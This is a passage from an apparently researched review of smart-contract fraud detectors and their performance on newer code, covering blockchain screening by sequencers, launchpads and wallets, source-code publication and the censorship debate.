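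Detectors that don't learn from examples can also become outdated. SADPonzi, which uses patterns written by experts, had a recall of 100% on the earliest group of schemes in the test, then 71%, 25% and 18% on later ones. (Elsewhere the paper gives 52% for the last group, which is still a large drop.) Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to the newer token-based schemes.

Some detectors do better than this on newer contracts. *PhishingHook* (2025) evaluated three models that detect contracts used in phishing, a fraud that tricks people into giving away access to their money. It trained the models on four months of contracts and tested them on contracts from each of the next nine months. The best model, which counts opcodes, had an average F1 score of about 89% across those nine months, compared with 93% on a random split of a different sample. The other two averaged 84% and 79%, compared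 with 90% and 86% on the random split.

The researchers also chose innocent contracts from the same months as the phishing contracts, so a model couldn't do well just by recognising a contract's age. The decline was modest, but nine months is short compared with the years the Ponzi data covers, and many phishers may have reused their code.

### Training on only the oldest contracts

*SEASONED* (2025) compares the two kinds of split more directly. It presents a detector for contracts that thieves deploy to exploit flaws in other contracts, so the victims are usually the users of an honest service. The detector doesn't target investor fraud, and the dataset deliberately leaves out Ponzi schemes and phishing, but the results are still useful for comparing ways of learning from code.

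The detector turns a contract's bytecode into a graph of instructions. Arrows show which instruction can run next, where data moves, and which instructions use the same stored values. During training, the detector learns to split the graph of each attacker's contract into a part that contains the attack and a remainder that looks harmless by itself. It then bases its verdict on the attack part as well as the whole graph, because the attack part should change less over the years than the code around it.

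The researchers collected 359 attacking contracts from June 2016 to January 2025 and 1,196 harmless ones. They trained the detector on either a random 10% of these or the oldest 10%, about 155 contracts in each case. They trained four standard graph neural networks the same way, using the same graphs. The table shows the F1 scores on contracts outside the training set.

| Detector | Random 10% | Oldest 10% | Oldest 20% |
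|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85% | 58% | 88% |
| GAT | 91% | 61% | 90% |
| GIN | 91% | 73% | 93% |
| RGCN | 98% | 64% | 97% |
| SEASONED | 99% | 93% | 98% |

All four detectors compared with SEASONED did much worse when they learned from the oldest 10% of contracts, even though the number of contracts was the same. SEASONED lost only six percentage points and was 20 points ahead of the next best detector. But most of the gap closed when the detectors learned from the oldest 20%. The oldest 10% may have contained an unusual share of attackers, so age might not explain the whole difference.

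When RGCN was trained on the oldest 10% of the data, it still caught every attacker, but 52% of its alarms were false. It seems to have flagged harmless contracts because they were unfamiliar. RPHunter may have had a similar problem. Wu and colleagues trained and tested it on rug pulls from before May 2024, and it raised false alarms far more often on tokens deployed that month than in the test. A detector trained only on old code may therefore cause more trouble for honest developers than for fraudsters.

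The researchers also tried SEASONED on disguised code. Its scores held in one kind of test and fell in another.

### Using what a language model has already learned

Labelled frauds are scarce, but language models have learned from a great deal of public code. In *ContractLens*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of malicious code in the internal calculations of three small language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

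A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the output of the previous one into new lists of numbers. Miao and colleagues averaged these numbers over a whole contract and trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on each layer. If **h** is the list of numbers from one layer, the probe calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*).

It multiplies each number in **h** by its weight in **w**, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability that the contract is malicious. Training changes only **w** and *b*, not the language model's own parameters.

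A probe can succeed for the wrong reasons, such as by recognising a programmer's style. Miao and colleagues therefore kept a layer only if it passed two further tests. Removing the malicious part of a contract had to change the layer's numbers much more than an unrelated edit of similar size did, and edits that left the program's behaviour alone, such as deleting comments, had to change them very little. The layers that passed were in the middle of each model.

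Within those layers, the researchers picked out the units that responded most strongly to malicious code and trained a final classifier on them. To check that these units mattered, they switched them off in two of the models. The accuracy of a probe on the full layers fell from 91.5% to 83.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 85.5% to about 81% in CodeGemma-7B. Switching off the same number of random units barely changed it.

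The team mainly reports AUROC, the ranking score that Camino and colleagues also used (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). ContractLens averaged between 0.95 and 0.96 on the three models. When the researchers asked the same models about the contracts, the AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.44, worse than guessing. The models' internal numbers evidently contained information that was missing from their answers. These models are far weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so their poor answers are little evidence of how a current model would answer.

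ContractLens also needs few labelled contracts to train its final classifier. With only 32, the classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.85 over seven kinds of malicious code, rising to 0.95 with more examples. But the researchers had already used many more labelled contracts to locate the right layers and units, so the result doesn't show that 32 are enough to build the entire detector.

ContractLens's definition of malicious is a bigger problem. The data come from BNB Smart Chain, and a contract counts as malicious if its source code contains any of ten features, including adjustable fees, blocklists and the power to create new tokens, even if nobody has misused them. About two thirds of the 32,141 contracts meet this definition, and so would USDT, whose owner can block users and charge fees. ContractLens therefore detects powers that could harm buyers, whether or not the contract is fraudulent.

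### Features and tokens that were new to the detector

Miao and colleagues then tested ContractLens on features missing from its training data. They removed all contracts with one feature, such as adjustable fees, from every stage of training, and tested whether the detector could distinguish those contracts from benign ones. They did this for each of five features, using the model CodeGemma-7B. Half of the test contracts were benign, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

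ContractLens averaged 73.5% accuracy on contracts with features missing from its training data, compared with 66.1% for the best rival. For adjustable fees, its accuracy was 67%, down from 84% when the training data included them. Some of what it learned about one feature carried over to others, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

The contrast is greater for a detector that relies more on training. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models*, trained SmartIntentV2 on 16,000 contracts and reported an F1 score of 93% on 10,000 others from the same collection. When Miao and colleagues tested the method on missing features, it averaged 60% accuracy, only ten points better than guessing.

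Another test used tokens deployed after the language model's release, so they couldn't have been in its training data. ContractLens averaged 77.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.84 across three kinds of restriction: honeypots, lists of blocked or approved addresses, and limits on transfers. The next best averages were 60% and 0.81.

This is a rare test on recent code of the kind that traps ordinary buyers, but it was probably tiny. The published percentages suggest test sets of just 16, 10 and 16 contracts. If so, a single contract changes the accuracy for one restriction by six to ten percentage points. The result is encouraging, but the lead over the other detectors could be partly luck.

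### FinDet on unfamiliar kinds of attack

Another way to avoid depending on old examples is to ask a language model to judge the contract, without training a classifier. *Revealing Adversarial Smart Contracts through Semantic Interpretation and Uncertainty Estimation* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes FinDet, which does this. Like SEASONED, FinDet looks for contracts that attack other contracts, and it does not cover rug pulls.

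FinDet translates a contract's bytecode into sentences using fixed templates. A language model summarises the contract as a whole and then each function. Separate software traces whether anything an outsider controls, such as the amount sent to the contract, can affect an operation that moves money. The language model then receives this information in six differently worded questions. Four include a misleading hint, because a well-supported verdict should not change in response to one.

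For each question, the model divides 100% among four labels: adversarial, suspicious, uncertain and benign. FinDet gives more weight to decisive answers. It measures indecision by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where the *p*ᵢ are the four probabilities, and weights each answer by roughly 1/*H*. An answer that gives every label 25% has an entropy of 1.39, using natural logarithms. One that gives 94% to a single label and 2% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.29, so it counts almost five times as much. FinDet ranks the labels in each answer, combines the weighted ranks, and raises an alarm if "adversarial" and "suspicious" together outweigh the other two.

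Liu and colleagues compared FinDet with two trained detectors, Lookahead and Skyeye. They then removed one type of attack at a time from the training data and tested all three detectors on the removed type. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of harmless contracts that a detector passes. The ranges come from two ways of averaging over the nine attack types.

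| Detector | Ordinary test | Attack type missing from training |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead | 82% | 65–67% |
| Skyeye | 90% | 74–75% |
| FinDet | 94% | 92% |

The trained detectors also had fewer examples to learn from in the second test, but the unfamiliar type of attack must have caused much of the drop. When Liu and colleagues kept all the attack types and used only a tenth of the training data, Lookahead still scored 76% and Skyeye 85%.

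However, the attacks were unfamiliar only to Lookahead and Skyeye. FinDet has no training set of its own to remove them from, and its language model may have been trained on public reports about them. A ten-day trial on BNB Smart Chain in April 2025 is better evidence, because those contracts were probably too new to be in the model's training data. FinDet detected all five publicly reported attackers and more than 20 that nobody had reported. Its scores also held up in a test on disguised contracts.

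FinDet's main drawback is false alarms. It flagged 4.8% of harmless contracts, compared with 0.1% for Lookahead and 0.3% for Skyeye. Liu and colleagues collected 13,210 contracts during the ten-day trial, and a 4.8% rate would have produced more than 600 false alarms. Users can raise the threshold for an alarm, but FinDet will then miss more attackers.

The careful preparation appears essential. When Liu and colleagues gave the model the translated code with a single direct question, it caught 98% of attackers but also flagged 57% of harmless contracts. In *The Deception Delta*, a German police study, Schefold (2026) found that 22 language models reading bytecode once, without tools, detected 41% of openly harmful contracts but only 21% of those designed to mislead.

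### No large test on contracts written by agents

No published study appears to have tested investor-fraud detectors on a large body of contracts written by AI agents. *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts* (2026) examined contracts written by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet and found that they often contained serious security flaws. But these were accidental flaws that a thief could exploit, and detectors for Ponzi schemes or honeypot tokens are not designed to find them.

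Some of the newer collections may include AI-written contracts without anyone knowing. Any prediction about fraud by agents is therefore inferred from tests on other contracts, most of which humans probably wrote.

Detectors could do better or worse than expected on contracts written by agents. Language models learn from public code, so an agent's Ponzi contract may closely resemble the ones researchers have already labelled. It may also look quite different, especially if the agent writes all the code from scratch.

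A proper test would also need honest contracts written by agents. If AI comes to write most smart contracts, as Allen and colleagues expect, the honest ones will probably far outnumber the frauds. RGCN's false alarms suggest that unfamiliar honest code can be as much of a problem for a detector as unfamiliar fraud.

### Which evidence works best on new code?

A detector can judge a contract by how closely it resembles past code, what its code means, what it does when it runs, or where the money goes. The table lists the most relevant published results for each approach. The results come from different kinds of test on different frauds, so the percentages can't be used to rank the detectors.

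| Evidence | Test | Result | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to past code | Opcode classifiers on newer Ponzi contracts | 23–45% recall | Before deployment |
| What the program means | SourceP on newer Ponzi contracts | 89% recall | Before deployment |
| What the program means | ContractLens on features missing from training | 73.5% accuracy | Before deployment |
| What it does when it runs | HoneyCheck on known honeypot tokens | 90% recall | Once there is a pool |
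| Where the money goes | Camino and colleagues' model on honeypot techniques missing from training | 91% recall | After payments |

Detectors that compare a contract's code with past code have the weakest evidence of working on new contracts. They are still useful because fraudsters copy so much, and the phishing results suggest that they can work for months without retraining. They might catch an agent that adapts a known scheme, but they have little basis for flagging a fraudulent contract that doesn't resemble earlier ones.

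The meaning of a program is a better basis for detection, since a Ponzi contract must contain a rule that pays old investors with new deposits, however its author writes the code. SourceP and FinDet both held up better than rivals that relied on more superficial features. SEASONED, which tries to isolate the attack, held up better than networks that used the same graphs without doing so. Current language models read code much better than those in most of these studies, so today's systems may do better still, but that is an untested guess.

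SADPonzi's decline shows that a fixed list of meanings isn't enough. TrapHunter's false alarms on recent tokens show that even a detector that reads a contract correctly may not be able to tell whether a power in it is fraudulent.

Running the program has the clearest advantage for honeypot tokens, because a failed sale is evidence of a honeypot whoever wrote the token. HoneyCheck's 90% recall was measured on tokens that humans probably wrote, but there is no obvious reason why authorship alone would change the result. A simulated sale is of little use for detecting a Ponzi contract that pays out normally while new deposits are arriving.

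Detectors can also learn from contracts' behaviour more broadly, as PonziGuard does in *Towards Effective Detection of Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2024). Its developers tested it on contracts from March 2024, which is closer to real use than testing on a random split of the data. Learning from behaviour should depend less on an author's style than counting opcodes does, but this is an inference, because nobody has published a test of it on contracts written by agents.

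How money moves depends little on how the code is written, which is why Camino and colleagues' model could recognise honeypots with unfamiliar tricks. But payments take time to accumulate, as De Rosa, Felber and Schiavoni (2025) point out in *ScamDetect*, their plan for a new detector.

The code of an ordinary rug pull may contain no evidence of fraud, so even a detector that understood new code perfectly could miss it. The only evidence may be trading data and the ownership of the pool's reserves, and the early predictions that Heydaridoost and colleagues made from trading data were poor even for existing tokens.

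## Checks before a contract goes live or a token is bought

A detector prevents a loss only if someone runs it before the money moves and can act on the result. An agent's owner and the companies that supply its model and wallet can do this, but a fraudster can operate without their checks. Other parties handle a contract before it reaches the blockchain, or a token before it reaches a buyer.

| Who could check | What they can examine | What they can refuse | Can the deployer go elsewhere? |
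|---|---|---|---|
| Block producers | Bytecode of a waiting deployment | To include it in their own blocks | Yes, another producer can include it |
| Operator of a secondary chain | Bytecode of a waiting deployment | To include it on that chain | Yes, to another chain, and sometimes round the operator |
| Relay services | Bytecode of a waiting deployment | To pass it on | Yes, to a competitor |
| Launchpads | The creator's choices within a template | To create the token | Yes, by deploying without a launchpad |
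| Block explorers | Bytecode and any published source | To display the token | Yes, the contract works without a listing |
| Exchange websites | The token, its pool and past trades | To offer the token for trading | Yes, buyers can reach the pool through other sites |
| Wallets | The token, its pool and the purchase about to happen | To send the purchase without a warning | No, the buyer chooses the wallet |

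### Block producers and relay services

Every Ethereum transaction waits until one of the computers that take turns producing blocks includes it. A producer can see the bytecode in a waiting deployment and could run a code-based detector on it. But a refusal lasts only until a more willing producer gets a turn. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if a share *s* of producers refuse a deployment and turns are random, the average wait is

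12 / (1 − *s*) seconds.

Screening by block producers would achieve little unless practically all of them took part. If 90% refuse to include a contract, the deployer waits two minutes, rising to 20 minutes if 99% refuse.

Ethereum's developers had planned to make such refusals harder. Under a proposed rule called FOCIL, a group of participants would list waiting transactions that the next block must include. In early December 2026 the developers dropped FOCIL from an upcoming upgrade to focus on protection against quantum computers, according to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site. That decision doesn't suggest that the developers want screening.

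Most wallets and agents reach the network through a relay service, a company whose computers pass transactions on. The company can refuse a deployment, but the deployer can switch to a competitor or run the necessary software at home. An agent's owner might still choose a relay service that screens deployments, to guard against the agent's mistakes.

### Secondary chains with a single operator

A secondary chain processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. One company usually runs the chain's sequencer, the computer that decides which transactions to include and in what order. *Sequencer Level Security* (2024) found that each of the six largest secondary chains had a single sequencer, and proposed using these sequencers to hold back harmful transactions.

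Under the proposal, the sequencer first simulates every waiting transaction on a copy of the blockchain. If one transaction could affect the outcome of another, it simulates them again in order. Transactions that look harmless go ahead, and the rest go into quarantine. A transaction can leave quarantine in several ways:

- The operator's staff decide that the alarm was false.
- The state of the blockchain changes so that the transaction would fail and do no harm.
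- The sender puts up collateral worth more than the damage the operator expects.
- A time limit expires.

The paper does not specify a detector, so it reports no precision or recall. The security company BlockSec sells a similar system called STOP, which also quarantines suspicious transactions before they reach a secondary chain. BlockSec advertises "near-zero false positives", but this means little without the number of innocent transactions tested.

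These systems mainly target thefts from existing contracts, where a simulation can show money leaving the victim. Simulating the deployment of a Ponzi contract would show no such loss, because nobody has paid in yet. Investors who pay in later do so voluntarily. To catch investor fraud at deployment, the operator would need a detector that assesses the code for signs of fraud.

Some secondary chains let users bypass the operator by submitting a transaction through Ethereum. In 2024 this took about a day on Arbitrum One and 12 hours on Optimism, Base and Blast. Starknet and zkSync Era had no such route. A fraudster can usually wait 12 hours before promoting a token, so screening on the first four chains would be easy to avoid unless it also covered this route.

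Zircuit, the chain built to try out the proposal, also screens transactions sent through Ethereum. If its sequencer considers one malicious, it permanently refuses the transaction and lets the sender recover any money attached. This seems to make users more dependent on the operator than before, although *Sequencer Level Security* argues that it doesn't, since a sequencer could already ignore transactions. Optimism, whose software Zircuit adapted, requires the operator to include transactions sent through Ethereum, and Zircuit had to change that rule to be able to refuse them.

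A deployer can also choose another chain, and most buyers are already on other chains. The tracking site L2BEAT put the value on Zircuit at $8.59 million in late June 2026 and the total for all secondary chains at $40.89 billion two weeks later, so Zircuit's share was about 0.02%. Zircuit may be small for reasons unrelated to screening, but few people currently benefit from its protection.

### Can a detector keep up with new contracts?

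FinDet's ten-day trial suggests that screening every deployment is affordable. Checking the trial's 13,210 contracts cost about $40, an average of $0.003 each. At that price, checking the roughly 95,000 contracts deployed on Ethereum each day in late 2025 would cost about $285 a day. Liu and colleagues collected the trial's contracts after deployment, but FinDet used only their bytecode, which a block producer or sequencer has before a contract goes live.

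Liu and colleagues found the 29 unreported attackers by checking a random sample with the help of experts. They didn't check every contract, so the detector's recall in the trial is unknown.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than cost, since FinDet's usual settings would have produced more than 600 of them in the trial. FinDet gives each contract a score between 0 and 1. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.7 cut the false-positive rate to 0.03% in tests, which would mean about four false alarms in the trial. However, one of the real attack contracts, which took about $26,000, scored only 0.615 and would have been missed at that threshold.

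In *Following Devils' Footprint*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tested SmartCat, a tool that detects contracts built to distort a token's price to cheat another contract, on new contracts as they appeared. It ran on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain for 50 days and raised 14 alarms, on average 99 seconds after deployment. By the time the researchers wrote the paper, seven of the contracts had not yet attacked, but the others had caused losses of $641,000. An early alarm doesn't help unless someone can act on it, and a sequencer could have held these contracts back.

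Both trials concern contracts that attack other contracts. They show that a detector can process new bytecode quickly enough, but not that it would recognise a new Ponzi scheme or honeypot token with as few false alarms.

### What launchpad templates prevent

Launchpads have an easier job because they supply the code. Reviewers can examine a launchpad's template once instead of examining every token.

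Dedaub's *Token Safety Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Dedaub sells the scanner used for the report, so it has a commercial interest in publicising dangerous tokens, but it publishes detailed counts. In the week from 23 to 29 November 2026, it analysed 161,427 tokens: 104,760 on BNB Smart Chain, 31,582 on Base, 22,586 on Robinhood Chain and 2,499 on Ethereum. Only about 2,800 had liquidity. In a simulation, 50 of these (1.8%) could be bought but not sold, and 49 of the 50 did not come from a known launchpad.

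The other rounded figures in the table follow from Dedaub's percentages.

| | From a known launchpad | No known launchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens analysed | About 101,000 | About 60,000 |
| Tokens with liquidity | About 1,550 | About 1,225 |
| Could be bought but not sold | 1 | 49 |
| Share of tokens with liquidity | Under 0.1% | 4.0% |

The one exception came from a launchpad called four.meme, so a launchpad's name doesn't guarantee safety. It also had the largest pool on Dedaub's list, at $3.03 million, although Dedaub warns that faulty price data make some of its liquidity figures impossible.

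Templates mainly prevent creators from adding their own rules. For instance, 54,797 tokens from the launchpad Flap had a trading fee, but only six Flap tokens had a fee that could be changed. Among tokens from no known launchpad, 3,050 had a trading fee and 495 had one that could be changed. Dedaub also found 421 tokens with code that lets another account move a holder's tokens without the holder's permission, which is normally required. All but one came from no known launchpad.

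However, many templates leave their users considerable power. Every token from Flap and another launchpad, Doppler, gave its owner some special privileges. Nearly all of Doppler's 6,671 tokens could be paused, and nearly all of Flap's had a list of blocked or approved addresses. Yet none of the 50 unsellable tokens came from either launchpad. A rule against such address lists would have rejected 68,087 tokens that week, most of them from Flap.

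Templates also don't stop creators from selling their own holdings and abandoning the token, as the losses on Pump.fun show. Dedaub's 50 tokens don't include this kind of fraud, or tokens whose owners had not yet blocked sales when the scanner tested them.

Someone who wants to stop buyers from selling a token needs code that a good template doesn't allow, so they will deploy it without a launchpad. The difference between the two columns therefore doesn't mean that launchpads prevented dozens of frauds. Templates are more useful for an honest owner who wants an agent to launch a token. If the agent's wallet permits launches only through a well-reviewed template, the agent can't write its own transfer rules.

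The lack of a known launchpad is only a weak warning sign for buyers. In the simulation, about 93% of the liquid tokens without a known launchpad could be both bought and sold, and another 3% couldn't be bought at all.

### What an alarm is worth when fraud is rare

Suppose a detector had a recall of 94% and a false-positive rate of 2%. These numbers are invented, but they would be good compared with the published detectors. The table shows how it would perform on the tokens with liquidity in Dedaub's report and on all the tokens, assuming the 50 honeypots are the only ones.

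| | Tokens with liquidity | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens checked | About 2,800 | 161,427 |
| Honeypots | 50 | 50 |
| Honeypots caught | 47 | 47 |
| Other tokens flagged | 55 | About 3,200 |
| Alarms that are right | 46% | 1.4% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but its alarms are less reliable in the second, only because it checks many more legitimate tokens to find the same honeypots.

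The assumption matters because nobody can simulate trades in a token without a pool. If honeypots were as common among the untested tokens as among the tested ones, 46% of the alarms would be right in both columns. But most tokens never attract any money, and a honeypot can't do harm if nobody can buy it.

A wallet only has to check a token when someone is about to buy it, so its situation is closer to the first column. More than half of the warnings are wrong, but a buyer who avoids every flagged token misses only 55 legitimate ones and still has about 2,700 tokens to choose from, three of which are honeypots. If the buyer picks at random, avoiding flagged tokens reduces the chance of getting a honeypot from 1.8% to 0.1%.

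A ban at deployment has to cover all new tokens, because nobody knows yet which ones will attract buyers. It would block about 69 innocent tokens for every honeypot. The creators of the innocent tokens would want someone to review the decisions. At 15 minutes per alarm, a week's reviews would take around 820 hours, or about 20 full-time jobs. Meanwhile, the creators of the 47 honeypots blocked that week could try another chain.

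Perhaps only 55 of the 3,200 innocent tokens would ever have had enough liquidity to matter, but those would include the projects with the most to lose from a blocked launch. Refunding the fee wouldn't make up for losing their customers.

For half of the alarms under a ban to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.03% of legitimate tokens, or one in 3,400. HoneyBadger probably came close to that rate with its narrow rules, and FinDet reached it with a high threshold, but both tools detect other kinds of contracts. Token detectors are far less precise on recent code, as the false alarms from TrapHunter and RPHunter showed.

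Delaying a suspicious token would do less harm than banning it. If a sequencer held the token for an hour while another program examined it, most honest creators would lose only that hour. But the delay would only postpone fraud unless the second check were better than the first.

### Warnings in wallets, exchanges and explorers

A wallet is well placed to warn a buyer because it has the details of the planned purchase, including the token, the amount and the buyer's account. It can use these to simulate selling the token just before the buyer confirms the purchase. The token's creator can't turn the check off or avoid it by moving to another blockchain that the wallet supports.

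VAULT's buyers paid so quickly that few would have had time to look up the token on a separate website, but a wallet could run a test like HoneyCheck's automatically. The test would still miss restrictions that the owner activates later, and it wouldn't cover purchases by sniper bots that don't use an ordinary wallet.

Exchange websites can warn buyers too, or leave a token out of their search results. But the pool is separate from the website, so buyers can still reach it through another website or with their own software. Removing a token from the main website would mostly protect people who come across it there. It would do less for subscribers to a Telegram channel, whose organisers can send them a link to another site.

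Block explorers can label a suspicious address or hide its page. Hiding the page doesn't stop the contract from working, though it might put off careful buyers. Warnings on websites haven't always had much effect. CoinMarketCap's warning about the Squid Game token didn't stop the price from rising. Comments on Etherscan may have helped against honeypot contracts, but those contracts targeted people who read code, and they were more likely than ordinary buyers to look at an explorer.

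A warning in the wallet should work better because it appears when the buyer is deciding, but this is a guess. HoneyCheck's developers measured whether it recognises honeypots but did not measure whether buyers heed it. Some meme coin buyers know they are gambling and may ignore anything that looks like a standard disclaimer.

The wording of a warning could help. "A test sale of this token failed" gives the developer a specific fact to check and, if necessary, correct, whereas "Malicious token" is an accusation that would be wrong more than half of the time with the detector in the example. *Centralized Sequencer Security vs. On-Chain Trust Networks*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how a wallet extension flagged its author, a developer, by mistake, and notes how easily such an error can cut developers off from their users. False warnings can therefore do harm even though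 a buyer can click past them.

### Should developers have to publish their source code?

Ethereum itself can't require source code because the network handles only bytecode. But an exchange website or wallet could refuse to show tokens without verified source, or display a stronger warning for them.

The main benefit of access to source code would be better checks. TrapHunter and SourceP can't work without it, and the language models in Schefold's police study missed most harmful contracts when they had only bytecode. Source code also lets an independent reviewer explain to buyers what a token's owner can do.

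Requiring verified source code wouldn't stop many frauds by itself. About two thirds of the tokens that Cernera and colleagues studied already had verified source, including VAULT. The researchers found VAULT's trap by reading its code, but its buyers evidently hadn't read it. A source requirement helps only if someone analyses the code in time and tells the buyer.

Publishing a contract's source code also puts honest developers at risk, because thieves can search it for flaws. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents have made this much easier. A thief needs only one flaw that works, and an agent can examine large numbers of contracts, test each suspected flaw on a copy of the blockchain and discard the ones that fail. Flaws are also harder to fix than in ordinary software, because most deployed contracts can't be changed and some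 have anonymous owners whom nobody knows how to reach.

The researchers tested three AI agents on 387 contracts with real vulnerabilities. When the source was published in the usual way, the agents identified the underlying flaw 23.5% of the time. That fell to 6.6% when the researchers applied their defence, DeLLMGuard, which keeps the source public but makes it harder for automated tools to work out how it relates to the running system.

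This doesn't make a good case for withholding source code. DeLLMGuard protected the main group of contracts better than withholding the source did. Without the source, users and outside reviewers lose their easiest way of checking a contract, while a determined thief can still analyze the bytecode, which is always public.

DeLLMGuard has a similar but smaller drawback. Auditors the project hires receive a full explanation of how the system fits together, but independent analysts have to reconstruct it, which Huang and colleagues accept is more work. A company that scans tokens for a wallet would usually have to do the same, so a defence against thieves can make it harder to protect buyers.

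Whether publishing source code helps reviewers more than thieves probably depends on the contract. A lending service may hold millions of dollars of its users' money, and they could lose all of it through a flaw in the code. A new token usually has a short contract and little money in its pool. Requiring source code from new tokens, but not from every contract, would give reviewers much of what they need and expose fewer valuable targets. Some risk would remain, because some tokens also have flaws that thieves can exploit.

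### The censorship objection

Many blockchain users object to screening on principle. They value Ethereum because anyone can use it without permission, and an operator with the power to refuse a Ponzi scheme could also refuse a competitor's product or a payment that a government dislikes. Screening would also require someone to decide what counts as fraud, which is difficult even for researchers with plenty of time.

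Sony launched Soneium, a secondary chain, in January 2025, and users soon created meme coins on it, including one named after AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The AIBO tokens were together worth $2.7 million at their peak, 13 hours after launch. Soneium then blocked the token, and its block explorer stopped showing it, according to Blockworks' *Sonieum launches mainnet to censorship complaints*. The chain's published rules allowed such blocks to protect intellectual property rather than buyers.

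Soneium said the measure was temporary and fully reversible, and that it would lift the restrictions once a project complied. In The Defiant's *sony layer 2 soneium fields user uproar over frozen memecoins*, one user put the losses at more than $100,000 and complained that Soneium had frozen contracts instead of approving developers in advance. For people who had already bought, the block had much the same effect as a honeypot token. An operator that intends to refuse a token should do so before anyone can buy it.

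Supporters of screening reply that the operators of secondary chains can already refuse transactions. *Sequencer Level Security* argues that a time limit on quarantine would prevent permanent censorship, because even a transaction the operator wrongly considers malicious would eventually go through. This is a reasonable answer for ordinary transactions, but it doesn't cover the transactions sent through Ethereum that Zircuit refuses permanently. A time limit also weakens the protection against fraud, since a Ponzi contract is just as dangerous after a day in quarantine.

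The paper also notes that blockchain communities have intervened in emergencies before. In 2010 the Bitcoin community changed its software to undo a transaction that had exploited a bug to create 184 billion bitcoins, and BNB Smart Chain halted in 2022 after a major theft. Holding back one transaction is less drastic than reversing part of a blockchain's history. But those interventions were rare, public responses to obvious failures, whereas a company that screens every deployment makes many small decisions that few people will examine.

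The forum post also notes that companies selling screening earn more if operators adopt it, so their advice about whether a chain needs it isn't neutral. Its author prefers rules in smart contracts, where everyone can inspect them and the owners of the assets can choose which ones apply. USDC's blocklist is one example. This approach also works on Ethereum itself, but users pay more in fees, and attackers can read the rules too. The author is developing such a system and has sought funding for it, so that advice isn't neutral either.

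Wallet warnings largely avoid the censorship objection because buyers can ignore them or switch wallets. They become more like censorship if the wallet blocks the purchase, or if most wallets buy their warnings from the same company. A mistake by that company could then keep an honest token from nearly all its potential buyers, even though every blockchain had accepted it.
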